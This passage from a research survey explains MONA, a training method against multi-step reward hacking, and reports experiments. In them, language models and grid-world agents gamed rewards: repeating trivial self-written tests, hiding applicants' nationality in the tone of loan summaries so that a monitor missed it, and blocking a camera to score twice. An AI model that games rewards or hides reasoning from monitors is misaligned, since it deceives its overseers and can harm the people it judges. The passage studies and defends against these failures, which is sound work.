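The REALab experiments used simulated approval, which avoided these difficulties. The network that gave the ratings had already learned the task from protected true rewards, which a designer with a real tampering problem would not have. Each approval agent also trained for about 100 million steps, although many stopped improving well before the end. If a person took four seconds to rate each action, 100 million ratings would take nearly 13 years without a break. Uesato and colleagues note that agents trained with other approval methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods were not decoupled.

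### Short-sighted learning with far-sighted approval

*MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), applies approval and short-sighted learning together to language models, without the separate question. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets an undeserved high reward through two or more steps that only work together, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have stopped.

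Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the reward that follows the second. A MONA agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Rewards from later steps never count toward earlier ones. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, co-author David Lindner explained why approval should not encourage the first step of such a hack: it usually looks odd. An overseer who doesn't see what the step is for still has no reason to rate it highly.

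#### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Both methods received the same reward for each step, so they differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy. With ordinary learning, it came to repeat one trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested its program only on a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on tests it had not written. This pattern held across ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good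 at these problems to have much to learn.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

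The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. The data marked English applicants for rejection, and the ordinary model described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

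The third setting, *Camera Dropbox*, is a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the original experiment's published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Ordinary agents cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. MONA agents never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent.

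MONA also worked on agents that began with a policy of always cheating, so it does more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat. However, these agents were trained with perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan several steps ahead to do well, and cheating returned if they planned too far ahead.

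#### Approval must not depend on what happened

Letting an overseer see the results of an action before rating it can make approval less safe. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, so the hidden bias came back. Cutting the link between the agent and its own later actions did not prevent this, because its reward still depended on the outcome.

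Judging actions in advance conflicts with *RLHS*, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge, but the two methods address different failures. Seeing the outcome helps evaluators catch an answer that merely sounds good, which is a single-step problem. It can also lead them to reward a plan whose early steps have corrupted the outcome they see. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have overseers judge actions in advance and to use other methods against single-step deception.

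Outcomes can still influence an overseer's approval even when she relies on predictions. If she set up a prediction market on whether a summary would lead to a high reward, traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet accordingly. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

#### What short-sighted learning gives up

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The model also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action she is rating. Decoupled approval weakens that incentive only if the deception raises all ratings equally.

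Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for people to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes short-sighted training as one safeguard but acknowledges that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval.

MONA also limits performance, because the agent won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't recognise. An example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues, who give this example, prove that if approval equals the return an expert would get after each action, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step, the agent chooses the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025,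 for which they thought monitoring and fixing individual hacks was enough.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods against deception by AI agents. It attributes such deception partly to rewarding only the final result, which leaves the steps in between unsupervised. But rewarding each step is not enough, because the ordinary models in the programming and loan tasks received step-by-step rewards and still learned to cheat.

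#### Learning to approve

A practical system would need approval from people or from a model trained to imitate their judgement. Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers, one that estimated the chance of intended behaviour and another the chance of cheating. The approval for an action was the difference between the two estimates.

The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath notes that longer training could improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back.
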